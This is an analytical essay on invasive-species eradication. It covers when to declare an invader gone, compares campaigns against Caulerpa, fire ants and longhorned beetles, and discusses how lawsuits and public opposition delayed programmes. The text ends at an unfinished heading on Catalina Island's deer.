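Japan's law on invasive species took effect in 2005, and the government formed a team of skilled local trappers, the Amami Mongoose Busters. They worked across steep forest with traps, and with dogs trained to find mongooses and their hiding places. By 2018 the total catch was more than 32,000 mongooses, according to PINA's *Government and communities unite to eradicate mongoose from Amami-Oshima* (2026). Trappers caught the last known mongoose that April, but the government waited until 2024 to declare the species eradicated on the island. The programme cost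 about ¥3.6 billion ($24 million).

The longer wait was reasonable. The mongoose population had grown from 30 to 10,000 in 21 years, an average of about 32% a year. At that rate, a pair that survived in 2018 would have become only about ten mongooses by 2024, few enough to miss in a large mountain forest. The dogs mattered at this stage because they can find a mongoose that never goes near a trap.

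### What the two-year and five-year rules miss

Many managers wait the usual two years without a detection for animals, or three to five for weeds, instead of calculating the probability that the invader is gone.

These rules don't account for how hard anyone has looked. Two years of nightly camera records and two years in which nobody visited the island both satisfy the animal rule. The rules also don't account for how fast the invader breeds, so the two-year rule suits rats much better than mongooses. If a rodent population grows tenfold every year, a pair becomes 200 in two years, and somebody will probably notice. A pair of mongooses growing at the average rate on Amami-Oshima would become three or four in that time.

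A rule that requires only a short wait is even riskier for weeds, because a site with no plants can still have thousands of living seeds. Panetta (2009), in *Seed persistence of the invasive aquatic plant, Gymnocoronis spilanthoides (Asteraceae)*, tested how long seeds of Senegal tea, a freshwater weed, survive. After three years, 27% to 61% of the buried seeds were still alive, depending on soil moisture. If seeds kept dying at the same yearly rate, 99% would be dead after 11 to 28 years.

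Buried seeds may not sprout every year, so three years without seedlings may only mean that conditions were poor for germination. Boneseed, a South African shrub that Western Australia is trying to eradicate, has a long-lived seed bank. *Two decades of progress targeting boneseed (Chrysanthemoides monilifera subsp. monilifera)* (2025) recommends detailed monitoring, with long-term funding, after workers remove the plants.

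Panetta's later model of weed programmes shows how long this can take. A site is active while workers still find plants there, and moves to monitoring once they find none. If a plant reappears, the site becomes active again and the wait starts over. Panetta applied the model to branched broomrape, a parasitic weed of crops in South Australia, and chromolaena, a tropical shrub in Queensland. The shortest possible programmes were 22 and 23 years. At the rate managers were progressing in 2008, they would need an average of 62 years for broomrape and 248 for chromolaena.

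Too many sites in the broomrape programme were going back from monitoring to active status, while too few in the chromolaena programme were reaching the monitoring stage. A manager who looked only at the years since the last find would not see which problem needed fixing.

### When it costs too much to keep looking

In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) call it "fanciful" to expect certainty that a weed is gone. They propose that managers stop looking when another survey would cost more than it is expected to save.

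Suppose each survey costs c and a false declaration costs E. Leaving aside the cost of killing any survivors that the surveys do find, the expected cost of planning n surveys is:

expected cost = nc + (1 − π)(1 − s)ⁿE

The table uses π of 0.5 and s of 0.4, with surveys at $10,000 each and a false declaration that would cost $1 million.

| Surveys | Cost of surveys | Expected cost of a false declaration | Total |
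|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $108,000 | $138,000 |
| 6 | $60,000 | $23,000 | $83,000 |
| 9 | $90,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| 12 | $120,000 | $1,000 | $121,000 |

Six surveys are cheapest, and if all six find no invaders, the probability of absence is about 96%. The cheapest number rises to 11 if a false declaration would cost $10 million instead of $1 million, or if the detection probability, s, is really 0.2 instead of 0.4. In this example, overestimating detection by a factor of two therefore leaves managers as many surveys short as underestimating the damage by a factor of ten.

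The model Regan and colleagues used also includes persistence, the chance that an undetected weed survives from one year to the next. If a weed's seeds die quickly, it is more likely to be gone with each year that passes, even without a survey.

Regan and colleagues applied their model to bitterweed, a yellow-flowered North American plant that poisons livestock. Workers in south-eastern Queensland had spent 39 years eradicating it from a site of about 50 hectares. According to the model, managers should declare success after three years of surveys that find no plants. Regan and colleagues judged that the programme had been cautious about when to stop.

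Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, used the same bitterweed data and got 11 years. Their method needs only a record of when people found the plant, not estimates of detection or persistence. Suppose surveyors find a weed four times in ten years and then not at all for five. If the weed were still there and just as easy to find throughout, each find would have a 10 in 15 chance of falling in the first ten years, and all four would fall there about 20% of the time. Five years without a find are therefore weak evidence that the weed is gone. After ten years without a find, the figure drops to 6%.

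This method gave a much higher probability than the earlier one that bitterweed was still present. But it assumes that people find surviving weeds at a constant rate, when sightings should become rarer as workers kill the plants. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009), in the full paper of the same title, found that allowing for a declining rate generally meant waiting even longer.

The 11-year answer seems safer for bitterweed, because surveyors could easily have overestimated their chance of finding the plant and nobody knew how long its seeds lived. According to the Queensland Government's *Bitterweed*, it can flower at only 5 cm tall, and people overlook it among other plants. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* (Rout, Thompson and McCarthy, 2009) similarly advises managers in uncertain cases to do at least as many surveys as the number that minimises expected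 cost.

### Declaring a large area clear

Managers who can't treat a whole region at once often divide it into zones, clear one zone, declare it free of the invader and move the crews to the next. Teams have used this method against coypus, or nutria, on the Delmarva Peninsula in the eastern United States.

The risk of wrongly declaring a zone free of an invader adds up over many zones. If managers are 95% sure that each of ten zones is free, the chance that all ten are free is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole region, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each zone.

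Intensive searching is expensive, so managers rely on cheaper methods after the crews leave, such as reports from the public. Any survivors should become easier to notice as they multiply. For example, suppose the public has a 5% chance each year of noticing and reporting the invader in each occupied map cell. If it stays in one cell, the chance of a report within five years is 23%. If it doubles the number of cells it occupies every year, the chance is 80%.

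By the fifth year, however, the invader would occupy 16 cells instead of one, and crews would have to clear them all. This approach works best for an invader that people recognise and that crews can still remove after a few years of growth. It would be a poor check for an insect that spreads 10 km a year.

### Declarations that proved wrong

Some false declarations of eradication do no harm. The coypu that turned up in England 11 months after the minister announced success was a lone old male, and the population did not recover.

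Canadian officials declared the Asian longhorned beetle, which kills hardwood trees, eradicated from the Toronto area in April 2013. But people found beetles nearby within months, and a second campaign lasted until 2020.

Bitterweed may be another case. Brisbane City Council's *Bitter weed* records that officials did not think the plant was still in Australia when they drafted Queensland's 2014 biosecurity law. The council lists it as prohibited, but the Queensland Government now lists it as a restricted plant that grows at one known location, near Mount Tarampa in the Lockyer Valley.

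The change suggests that the weed survived the eradication programme. The council lists the same place as the only known site in Queensland, so the plants more likely grew from old seed than from a new introduction. If so, the programme stopped too soon, even though its stopping date had looked cautious in the model. Residents must now report any bitterweed within 24 hours and may not move or sell it. The damage so far is probably small because there is only one known site, but workers would have to clear it again and then wait for the seed bank to die out, which has already taken longer than they expected.

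## Three rapid responses compared: Caulerpa, fire ants and Asian longhorned beetles

The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia*, the red imported fire ant and the Asian longhorned beetle have each invaded several places, and the authorities there responded very differently. Comparing campaigns against a single species removes some of the variation that makes large databases hard to interpret. The sites still differ in climate, terrain and much else, so a comparison can suggest but not prove why one campaign worked and another didn't.

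### One square metre off Monaco

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a bright green tropical seaweed prized by aquarium keepers, and the aquarium strain tolerates cold water and low light. It spreads by breaking apart. Walters reports in *Ecology and Management of the Invasive Marine Macroalga Caulerpa taxifolia* that a fragment only 4 mm long can survive and attach itself within two days, so an anchor or propeller can start new patches by breaking the seaweed.

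In 1984 divers saw about one square metre of *Caulerpa* beneath the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco. Nobody removed it, and scientists and officials argued for years about whether it had come from the museum's tanks and whether it would do harm. By 1989 it covered about a hectare, and by the end of 2000 it had colonised roughly 13,100 hectares of seabed in six countries. After the seaweed reached America, Woodfield wrote in *Noxious Seaweed Found in Southern California Coastal Waters* that the governments of France, Spain, Monaco and Italy had been unable to control it.

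The Monaco patch grew from one square metre to a hectare in five years, multiplying by 6.3 a year on average. At that rate it would have covered about 250 m² in 1987, three years after people first saw it. Crews in California later treated colonies under plastic sheets of up to 500 m², so the Monaco patch may still have been small enough in 1987 to fit under a single sheet.

The seaweed has retreated from much of the French coast since the mid-2000s. Nobody could have relied on this in 1984, and biologists don't fully understand why it happened.

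### The same seaweed in California

On 12 June 2000, divers were mapping eelgrass for a power plant in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, about 50 km north of San Diego, when their leader noticed a plant that didn't belong there. The discovery was luck, since nobody was searching for Caulerpa, but the United States had already put it on the federal list of noxious weeds in 1999 because of its spread in the Mediterranean.

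The seaweed covered 0.13 hectares, or 0.3% of the 42 hectares of lagoon it was scattered through. Press coverage led to a second discovery a few weeks later in Huntington Harbour, where the seaweed was growing in two basins covering about four hectares. Nobody knows when it reached either site, but it probably came from home aquariums and had been there for several years.

In *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia*, Anderson describes the arguments that followed. Nobody had ever eradicated a marine alga in the United States, and experience in the Mediterranean was discouraging. Some seaweed specialists wanted to study how the plant grew in the lagoon before anyone killed it. But California had made progress against much larger infestations of hydrilla, a freshwater weed, by acting immediately and persistently. State and federal agencies, local groups and the power company formed the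 Southern California Caulerpa Action Team, which chose eradication.

The team tested several herbicides in small containers, but only bleach visibly damaged the seaweed within a few hours. Dredging would have been expensive, and a trial stirred up so much sediment that the divers couldn't see. Divers placed plastic frames over the colonies, covered them with thick black sheeting, sealed the edges with bags of gravel and pumped in chlorine solution. For smaller patches they left out the frame and put chlorine tablets under the sheet, which was much easier. The sheets kept the chlorine in, stopped fragments from drifting away and covered a margin of apparently clean seabed around each colony.

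Treatment began 17 days after the discovery. A lack of money could easily have delayed it, but a specialist at the regional water board had the invasion classed as equivalent to an oil spill. That released $100,000 from an emergency clean-up fund almost at once and sped up the permits. The power company helped provide the rest of the $200,000 starting budget. The work later cost about $1.2 million a year.

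Divers found no more Caulerpa in Agua Hedionda after September 2002, or in Huntington Harbour after November 2002, according to the California Water Boards. They kept searching until officials announced eradication in July 2006. Before the announcement, Merkel & Associates' *Caulerpa taxifolia Eradication and Surveillance at Agua Hedionda Lagoon* (2006) put the certainty that the lagoon was clear at 99.86% under average conditions, and at 97.71% if any remaining patches were small and the water murky.

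The two eradications cost an estimated $7.7 million, not counting staff time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Invasive algae species in Newport Harbor is not 100% gone* (2022). Agua Hedionda lagoon accounted for $6 million of that (Southern California Wetlands Recovery Project, *Agua Hedionda Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication Program*). California's successful campaigns against land weeds covering 1.1 to 100 hectares cost an average of about $144,000 at Rejmánek and Pitcairn's hourly rate. Clearing the lagoon cost about 40 times as much, presumably because divers had to search it repeatedly in poor visibility. At a 5% discount rate, though, the $7.7 million was worth spending if it prevented more than $385,000 of damage a year.

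Nobody appears to have found *Caulerpa taxifolia* in California since. A relative, *Caulerpa prolifera*, turned up in Newport Bay in 2021, and Dawson (2024) lists another Caulerpa infestation in San Diego Bay in 2023. By March 2022, officials had spent about $640,000 in Newport and expected to need another $285,000 to finish the first phase. California banned sales of *Caulerpa taxifolia* in 2001, but Dawson still names the aquarium trade as the main way Caulerpa arrives. Surveyors can't yet detect *C. prolifera* from DNA in the water, so divers have to look for it.

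### The American fire ant campaign

Red imported fire ants come from South America and nest in the ground. When something disturbs a nest, the workers swarm out and sting. Young queens fly off to start new colonies, and people carry the ants much further in soil, turf and potted plants.

The ants reached Mobile, Alabama, in the 1930s, but a federal eradication campaign didn't begin until 1957. By then the ants had spread over roughly eight million hectares. Aircraft scattered granules of heptachlor and dieldrin, two long-lasting insecticides that also killed birds, fish and farm animals. Rachel Carson used the campaign as one of her main examples of reckless spraying in *Silent Spring* (1962).

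In the early 1960s the government switched to mirex, a slow-acting poison mixed into bait. This was a better way to attack a colony, because workers carry the bait home and feed it to the queen before they die. But mirex lasted for years in the environment, built up in animals and appeared in people's body fat. The Environmental Protection Agency had ended its use by 1978. The bait also killed native ants that compete with fire ants, and fire ants often moved back into treated land faster than the native species did.

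The campaign cost more than $200 million, or only about $4 per hectare treated. The ants continued to spread because crews could never treat the whole range at once and queens kept flying in from untreated land.

### New Zealand and Brisbane

New Zealand has found three small infestations of fire ants, at Auckland Airport in 2001, the port of Napier in 2004 and nearby Whirinaki in 2006, and eradicated all of them. Each time, crews poisoned the nests, spread bait around them, restricted the movement of soil and searched the area for years afterwards.

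Brisbane was less fortunate. In 2001 people found fire ants in two places there, the port and the western suburbs. North Coast Voices' *For around 43 years the invasive Fire Ant has been expanding* (2024) states that the port had 470 colonies and that the ants may have arrived up to 20 years earlier. North Coast Voices is a blog hostile to the eradication programme, so it is a weak source for the arrival date.

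The programme eradicated the port's ants but not the larger western population. According to a timeline from the National Fire Ant Eradication Program (2023), scientific reviewers concluded in 2006 that the work had delayed the ants' spread by 10 to 12 years and that eradication might still be possible. The timeline also lists a separate infestation from Argentina, found in 2006 at Yarwun in central Queensland, which the programme later eradicated. But in 2010 another set of reviewers advised the programme to concentrate on containment for 18 to 24 months, and it moved resources into searching for nests with airborne cameras.

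Reviewers in 2021 estimated that Queensland's fire ants were spreading by 4.9 km a year, compared with 48 km in the United States and 80 km in China, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program reviews*. The eradication programme probably accounts for much of the difference, but nobody knows how fast the ants would have spread in Queensland without it. The reviewers still thought eradication was technically possible by 2032 if governments spent far more and changed the strategy.

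In March 2026 the consultancy GHD found that treatment under the new plan was behind its targets. It rated the plan "amber", meaning that success appeared feasible but significant problems needed attention. GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026) covers management and wasn't meant to judge whether eradication is technically feasible, so the rating is only weak evidence that the ants can be eradicated. GHD also urged managers, 25 years into Brisbane's campaign, to define more clearly what would trigger a switch to containment. The butterfly advisers in New Zealand had recommended settling that kind of stopping rule before a campaign starts.

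The ants now reach west to Oakey, on the Darling Downs, and south to the Tweed River, and people have found them in parks near the centre of Brisbane (Country News, *Invasive fire ants continue march into inner city park*). In July 2026 the Queensland Government (2026) announced that aerial baiting had cut ant numbers by an average of 86% in some of the worst areas. But if the surviving ants doubled in number every year, they would return to their earlier numbers in less than three years.

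In August the eradication programme began treating the core of the infestation for the first time, after years of focusing on containment, according to Local Ipswich News' *Fire ant war moves deeper into Ipswich as part of new strategy* (2026). Britain's first coypu campaign also worked inwards from the edge, and animals from the untreated centre kept moving into cleared land. Queensland has tried to reduce the risk of this with a separate taskforce that suppresses ants in the urban core.

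Ships or aircraft can also bring in new ants while the old infestation remains. In September 2026 federal staff found a nest at a freight facility in Enfield, Sydney. Tests showed it had probably come from overseas in a container, and dogs found no other nests nearby (Xinhua, *Invasive fire ants detected at western Sydney freight facility*, 2026). In November a member of the public reported another nest, probably about a year old, in Auburn, a few kilometres away. Crews destroyed it within days but then found more ants (The Queenslander, *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced*, 2026).

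The Auburn colony is harder to eradicate because it has several queens. Poison has to reach all of them, and such colonies readily start new nests nearby. By late November, investigators had not determined how far the infestation extended.

### Longhorned beetles in Chicago, Kent and Ontario

Asian longhorned beetles usually reach new countries as larvae inside wooden crates and pallets. Females chew pits in the bark of maples and other hardwoods and lay their eggs there. The larvae tunnel through the wood, usually for a year or more, before emerging as adults through holes the width of a pencil. Repeated attacks kill the tree. Eradication crews fell and chip infested trees, then fell nearby trees or inject them with insecticide.

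The Asian longhorned beetle turned up in Chicago in 1998. Crews removed fewer than 2,000 trees, and officials declared it eradicated in 2008. In Kent, in southern England, inspectors found it in 2012 near a business that imported stone. It had probably been there for about a decade, but only 66 trees proved to be infested. Crews felled about 2,200 trees, and the government declared the beetle eradicated in 2019.

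Ontario needed two attempts to eradicate the Asian longhorned beetle because officials declared success too soon in 2013. The first attempt began on the northern edge of Toronto in 2003, and crews removed nearly 30,000 trees. In the second, near the city's airport, they removed about 7,500.

### The long campaigns in the United States

The first American infestation of Asian longhorned beetles was discovered in Brooklyn in August 1996, probably at least ten years after the beetle arrived. The beetle later appeared in other parts of New York and in Massachusetts, Ohio and South Carolina. The USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) has declared many areas free of the beetle, including Manhattan and Staten Island in 2013 and Brooklyn and Queens in 2019 (APHIS, 2026). Part of Long Island remains under quarantine.

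The same agencies dealt with the two Massachusetts infestations at almost the same time, which makes them useful to compare. In Worcester, the beetle had been spreading for ten years or more when a resident noticed it in 2008. The programme there has surveyed more than 11 million trees and removed 36,263. In Boston, only six trees were infested when the beetle was found in 2010, and the city was clear by 2014. Nursery Management's *ALB eradicated from Boston* reports a three-year wait there, during which surveys found no beetles.

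The table shows how the four remaining campaigns stood in the 2025 financial year, using figures from APHIS's *PPQ 2025 Annual Report*.

| Area | First found there | Trees surveyed | New infested trees | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worcester County, Massachusetts | 2008 | 173,047 | 0 | – |
| Long Island, New York | 1996 | 72,574 | 4 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Clermont County, Ohio | 2011 | 250,803 | 37 | 1 in 6,800 |
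| South Carolina | 2020 | 85,538 | 777 | 1 in 110 |

These rates are only a rough guide, because surveyors choose where to look. Still, the beetle appears close to eradication in Worcester and on Long Island. APHIS requires at least four years without a beetle before it declares an area clear, and a single survey of a large wooded area can take several years, so the last stage is slow even if no beetles remain.

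In Ohio, crews have removed about 118,000 trees, far more than anywhere else in the country. The quarantine there shrank from 127 km² in 2022 to 114 km² in 2025, and the state announced the release of another 16 km² in August 2026, according to *ODA releasing approximately 4,000 acres from Asian Longhorn Beetle Quarantine* (Ohio's Country Journal, 2026).

South Carolina is much further behind. A homeowner in Hollywood, near Charleston, reported a dead beetle on 29 May 2020. A state employee collected it the same day, and inspectors confirmed infested trees on 11 June. But APHIS and its partners didn't announce their eradication plan until 9 November, according to Nursery Management's *APHIS begins eradicating Asian longhorned beetle infestation*. The beetle had probably been there since about 2012.

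By 10 July 2026, surveyors had found 13,140 infested trees and crews had removed 9,174 of them, according to Clemson University's *Clemson refines Asian longhorned beetle quarantine* (2026). Beetles could still emerge from the nearly 4,000 that remain, or 30% of the known infested trees. Much of the area is swampy forest, where crews struggle to survey or fell trees.

In September, APHIS (2026) added 65 km² to the Hollywood quarantine, so crews have to clear a larger area than they had planned. Officials had described the changes to the quarantine that summer as a better understanding of where the beetle lived, not a setback, and they may be right that the beetles had been there all along.

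### Why ten hidden years need not be fatal

Adult longhorned beetles can fly, but most stay on or near the tree they emerged from while it is alive. An infestation spreading outwards at 0.3 km a year would have a radius of 3 km after ten years and cover about 28 km². Fire ants would spread 3 km in about seven months at Queensland's rate of 4.9 km a year, and in about three weeks at the American rate. Beetles that go unnoticed for ten years can therefore occupy a smaller area than fire ants that go unnoticed for one.

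The beetle also multiplies slowly. A generation usually takes one or two years, and a female lays only a few dozen eggs. The Kent infestation reached 66 trees in ten years, which is growth of about 50% a year if it began with one tree. By comparison, the seaweed off Monaco increased sixfold each year in its early years.

Cutting down and chipping a tree kills every egg and larva inside, so removing the infested trees leaves nothing like a seed bank. The beetle attacks only certain hardwoods, so surveyors have fewer trees to check. Its exit holes stay visible for years, and specialists can count the growth rings that formed over old holes to work out when beetles left a tree and trace where the infestation began.

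But the beetle's slow natural spread helps crews only if people don't move it in firewood and logs, so a quarantine on moving wood is essential. In August 2025 two off-duty staff found an infestation at a shopping centre in Mount Pleasant, according to Clemson University's *Clemson officials find Asian longhorned beetle in Mount Pleasant*. It was 24 to 32 km from the core infestation in South Carolina. At 0.3 km a year, the beetles would have needed at least 80 years to get there unaided, so someone probably carried them.

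### Area, delay, detectability or funding

The table summarizes the campaigns. Cost data for individual beetle campaigns are patchy, so the table gives the number of trees removed as a rough measure of effort. The American beetle campaigns together have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

| Campaign | Found | Extent at the start | Probable time present | Wait before treatment | Cost or trees removed | Late 2026 |
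|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caulerpa, Monaco | 1984 | 1 m² | Unknown, probably short | Left to spread | – | Widespread, but receding in France |
| Caulerpa, California | 2000 | 0.13 ha within 42 ha, plus a 4 ha site | Several years | 17 days | $7.7 million | Eradicated |
| Fire ants, United States | 1930s | 8 million ha in 1957 | About 20 years by 1957 | About 20 years | Over $200 million | Failed |
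| Fire ants, New Zealand | 2001, 2004, 2006 | A few nests at most | Probably short | Days | – | Eradicated |
| Fire ants, port of Brisbane | 2001 | 8,300 ha | Up to 20 years | Months | Included below | Eradicated, then partly reinvaded |
| Fire ants, western Brisbane | 2001 | Larger than the port | Up to 20 years | Months | A$1.28 billion committed to 2027 | Still spreading |
| Beetle, Chicago | 1998 | Some city neighbourhoods | Several years | Months | Under 2,000 trees | Eradicated |
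| Beetle, Kent | 2012 | 66 trees | About 10 years | Months | 2,200 trees | Eradicated |
| Beetle, Ontario | 2003 | Part of greater Toronto | Several years | Months | About 36,000 trees | Eradicated at the second attempt |
| Beetle, Boston | 2010 | 6 trees | Unknown | Months | – | Eradicated |
| Beetle, Worcester | 2008 | Much of a city and nearby woods | 10 years or more | Months | 36,263 trees | No new finds in 2025 |
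| Beetle, New York | 1996 | Parts of the city and Long Island | 10 years or more | Months | 8,848 trees on Long Island alone | City clear, Long Island nearly so |
| Beetle, Ohio | 2011 | Over 100 km² | Several years | Months | 118,000 trees | Shrinking |
| Beetle, South Carolina | 2020 | 152 km² quarantined | About 8 years | 5 months | 34,000 trees | Quarantine growing |

Within each species, smaller infestations were generally quicker or cheaper to remove, as with New Zealand's few fire ant nests and the beetle-infested trees in Boston (six) and Kent (66). Area is a weaker guide to the outcome across species. Crews cleared fire ants from 8,300 hectares at the port of Brisbane, while managers in Monaco did not remove a single square metre of Caulerpa in time, and it became the starting point of one of the world's best-known invasions.

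Monaco also shows why it matters whether one measures the delay before detection or the delay after it. People found the patch when it was tiny, so all the harmful delay came after detection. In Kent the beetle went undetected for about a decade, yet crews still eradicated it. At the early Monaco rate, the seaweed would have grown by about 9% during California's 17-day wait, but would have more than doubled during a wait as long as South Carolina's.

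Detectability alone doesn't explain these results. Fire ants build visible mounds, sting people and have a scent that dogs can follow, while beetle larvae spend most of their lives hidden inside trees. By that measure, Brisbane should have had an easier task than Kent. Tobin and colleagues found much lower odds of success against borers in general, so the longhorned beetle may be an exception because it spreads slowly. Poor detectability does help explain why beetle campaigns last so long and why Ontario declared success too soon.

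Higher total spending went with worse results, mainly because large infestations attract large budgets. The two most expensive fire ant efforts failed or remain unfinished. Spending per hectare is more informative. California spent about $167,000 per hectare on Caulerpa across its two sites, while the American fire ant campaign spent about $4. Even allowing for inflation and the cost of diving, the ant campaign had little money for the area it covered.

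Underfunding, which many people blame for Brisbane's troubles, is a plausible explanation for the years before 2023 but fits the recent record less well. Australian senators have called for an end to stop-start funding, according to AAP's *Australia warned to wage all out war on fire ant menace*, and an opinion article, The Point's *Australia has already run the experiment of underfunding fire ant eradication* (2026), argues that years of underfunding let the ants gain ground. But GHD found that the programme had apparently underspent its budget while falling behind on treatment. Three independent reports cited in a government reply published by the Queensland Parliament also criticised how the programme had been managed.

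The two Brisbane populations offer the best test among these cases. Both were found in 2001, and the same programme treated them with the same baits and budget, so differences in detectability or response can't easily explain why only the port's ants disappeared. The western population covered a larger area, which may be why it survived, but it also lived in suburbs where people constantly move soil and turf. The comparison can't separate these two possible causes.

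Sydney may soon provide another test of rapid response. The Auburn ants were found after about a year, crews treated the first nest within days, and funding is available. If the infestation covers only a few sites, crews can probably eradicate it, judging by New Zealand's record. But if queens have already spread around the city in soil or freight, the fast response to the first nest will have made much less difference.

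## Public opposition, lawsuits and slow authority

Managers may know where an invasive species is and how to remove it but still be unable to start. Sometimes no agency has a duty to act, or landowners won't let crews in. In other cases, a court stops the work, or the public rejects the method or the killing itself. These obstacles need different remedies. A new law can require an agency to act or give crews a right of entry, for example, but it won't persuade people who think the killing is wrong.

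Opponents can only cost managers an eradication that was feasible when they stopped it. A lawsuit against a hopeless campaign may save money.

### The grey squirrel in Italy

American grey squirrels displace Europe's native red squirrel. People brought them to Piedmont, in north-western Italy, in 1948, and they stayed in a single park on the edge of Turin until 1970. *The grey squirrel in Italy* (Genovesi, 2000) describes an attempt by the National Wildlife Institute, a government body, to remove them. Genovesi coordinated the work, so this is a participant's account.

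The institute and the University of Turin planned a trial in Racconigi Park, a fenced estate of 150 hectares with about 350 grey squirrels. They consulted conservation and animal rights groups first, and agreed to test an anaesthetic that would make the squirrels unconscious before staff killed them. Trapping began in May 1997, and in about ten days staff caught 188 squirrels, more than half the population. The anaesthetic worked in under a minute.

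In June three animal rights groups took Genovesi and the institute's director to court, and the trial removal stopped. Opponents called the anaesthetic box a gas chamber and asked the prime minister to suspend both officials and close the institute.

The three charges were illegal hunting, cruelty and damage to state property. The institute could carry out research on wildlife but could not run pest control itself, so the hunting charge depended on which of these the court considered the removal of about 200 squirrels to be. The cruelty charge concerned two nursing females. The charge of damage to state property was possible because Italian law treats wildlife as belonging to the state.

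In December 1999 the judge convicted both officials of illegal hunting and cruelty. The judge imposed a fine of about $1,500 and 20 days in jail, which was commuted to a further $750 fine. The judge cleared them of damaging state property, partly because an environment ministry official testified that the eradication trial was meant to protect the red squirrel, which also belonged to the state. An appeal court later acquitted them of the other charges, but by then about three years had passed.

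Bertolino (2003) reports in *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy* that preliminary results showed eradication was feasible. The trapping alone is weak evidence for this, because the trial ended before staff reached the squirrels that were hardest to catch.

The squirrels' distribution is better evidence. In 1997 the Piedmont squirrels lived in scattered woods on the farmland around Turin, at least seven kilometres from the continuous forests of the Alps and the Barolo hills, so crews might have removed them one wood at a time. By 2000 the squirrels had reached the edge of the Alps, and Genovesi no longer considered eradication from Italy feasible.

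The lawsuit therefore probably deprived Italy of a real chance to clear Piedmont, though success was not certain. Clearing the whole country would also have meant removing separate populations in Genoa and the Ticino valley. The squirrels had already been in Piedmont for 49 years when the case went to court, so most of the delay came before the lawsuit.

A model that Genovesi cites predicted that the squirrel population would grow exponentially over the next ten years and colonise the Alps by 2007. The squirrel kept spreading, but the forecast was much too early. Later models put its arrival in France and Switzerland decades further off.

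### When no agency has to act

Governments can lose years without a lawsuit. In Monaco, nobody had a clear duty to remove *Caulerpa* while scientists and officials argued about it.

Italy's handling of grey squirrels in the Ticino valley, where people introduced them in 1994, shows how divided authority can slow a response. In 2007 the committee that oversees the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, asked the national government to urge the Lombardy region, which was to do the work, to start eradicating the squirrels without further delay. The committee later opened a case file against Italy, and the government was still answering it in 2015, according to the Italian Ministry of the Environment's *Eradication and trade of the American Grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy* (2015). Italy's current national management plan for the species dates from 2023.

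The European Union's deadlines for listed species address this kind of delay by requiring a government to decide. They can't prevent the other three causes.

### Private gardens and citrus canker in Florida

Eradication requires access to every property where the invader might live, whereas control can succeed despite a few refusals. If an infestation covers 150 properties and each owner has a 1% chance of refusing entry, the chance that at least one refuses is 78%. A single refusal can defeat the campaign if the invader can breed on that property.

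Florida faced this problem on a large scale after inspectors found citrus canker near Miami's airport in 1995. This bacterial disease scars fruit, weakens trees and spreads between them in wind-blown rain. No treatment cures it, so crews felled each infected tree and every other citrus tree within 125 feet (38 metres), even those that looked healthy.

Canker kept appearing outside these circles. Government plant pathologists studied its spread through gardens around Miami and found that a radius of 1,900 feet (579 metres) would include about 95% of the new infections arising from a diseased tree within a month. The state adopted that distance in 2000. The new circle covered about 105 hectares, about 230 times the area of the old one, so a single infected tree could now lead to the destruction of healthy trees in hundreds of gardens.

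Homeowners and local governments in Broward County, north of Miami, sued, and between 2000 and 2004 they won injunctions that halted much of the felling there for long periods. They argued that the state was destroying healthy trees without fair payment, and that it had adopted the 1,900-foot rule before the researchers published their study. Judges also objected to warrants that covered a whole area instead of identifying individual properties. Florida's Supreme Court upheld the felling law in February 2004. Hurricanes in 2004 and 2005 then spread canker across the state's commercial groves, and in January 2006 the US Department of Agriculture gave up on eradication. By then, crews had destroyed more than 16 million trees, most of them commercial.

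It is uncertain whether the campaign would have succeeded without the lawsuits. Florida had eradicated canker before, so the aim was plausible. But by 2000 the disease had spread through much of greater Miami, after crews had spent more than four years felling trees in too small a circle around each infected one. If crews had cleared Broward by 2004, the hurricanes would have spread canker from fewer infected trees, but they might still have spread enough to defeat the campaign.

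The owners had a stronger case on compensation. The state offered a $100 shop voucher for the first tree and $55 for each additional tree. In 2008 a Broward jury awarded owners about $11.5 million more, but the governor vetoed funding for such awards as late as 2017. The state still owed the extra money, and it did not get the cooperation that a better initial offer might have secured.

### A moth that was probably past eradicating

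The light brown apple moth is native to Australia, and its caterpillars feed on hundreds of kinds of plants. In early 2007 officials confirmed that a retired entomologist had caught it in his garden in Berkeley, California. The state predicted heavy losses to farmers and announced an eradication programme. That autumn, aircraft sprayed towns around Monterey Bay with a synthetic version of the moth's sex pheromone to stop males from finding females.

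Hundreds of residents reported breathing problems and other symptoms. State health reviewers could neither establish nor rule out a link to the spray. The state had begun spraying without an environmental impact report, arguing that the moth was an emergency. In spring 2008, judges in Santa Cruz and Monterey counties rejected that argument and ordered the state to stop spraying until it had produced a report. Officials dropped aerial spraying over cities in June and later gave up on eradication.

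Residents brought this lawsuit mainly because they were worried about their health, but it also helped to end an eradication plan that probably had little chance of working. Traps had caught the moth around both San Francisco Bay and Monterey Bay, so it had almost certainly been there for years. Several University of California entomologists argued publicly that it was too widespread to eradicate, and nobody had used pheromone alone to remove a moth from such a large area. The predicted crop losses did not occur, and much of the cost to growers came from the quarantine itself.

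### Lord Howe Island

Opposition on Lord Howe Island both delayed and improved the eradication of rats and mice. Officials began studying the idea in 2001 and had funding by 2012, but crews didn't spread bait across the island until 2019. Residents worried that children would find poison pellets, tourism would suffer, and native birds would die. In a 2015 poll, only 52% supported the plan.

Eradication was at least as feasible in 2019 as in 2012. Rats had reached the island from a grounded ship in 1918 and, like those on South Georgia, had long since stopped spreading. During the delay, however, they kept eating native birds, insects and seeds.

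Several objections changed the work. The New South Wales government commissioned an independent review of the risks to human health. Crews baited the settlement from the ground, and keepers held most of the island's woodhens, a rare flightless bird, in captivity until the danger passed. Residents saw live rats again in 2021, and crews had to carry out a second, smaller response. The woodhen population has since grown to several times its former size.

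### Catalina Island's deer

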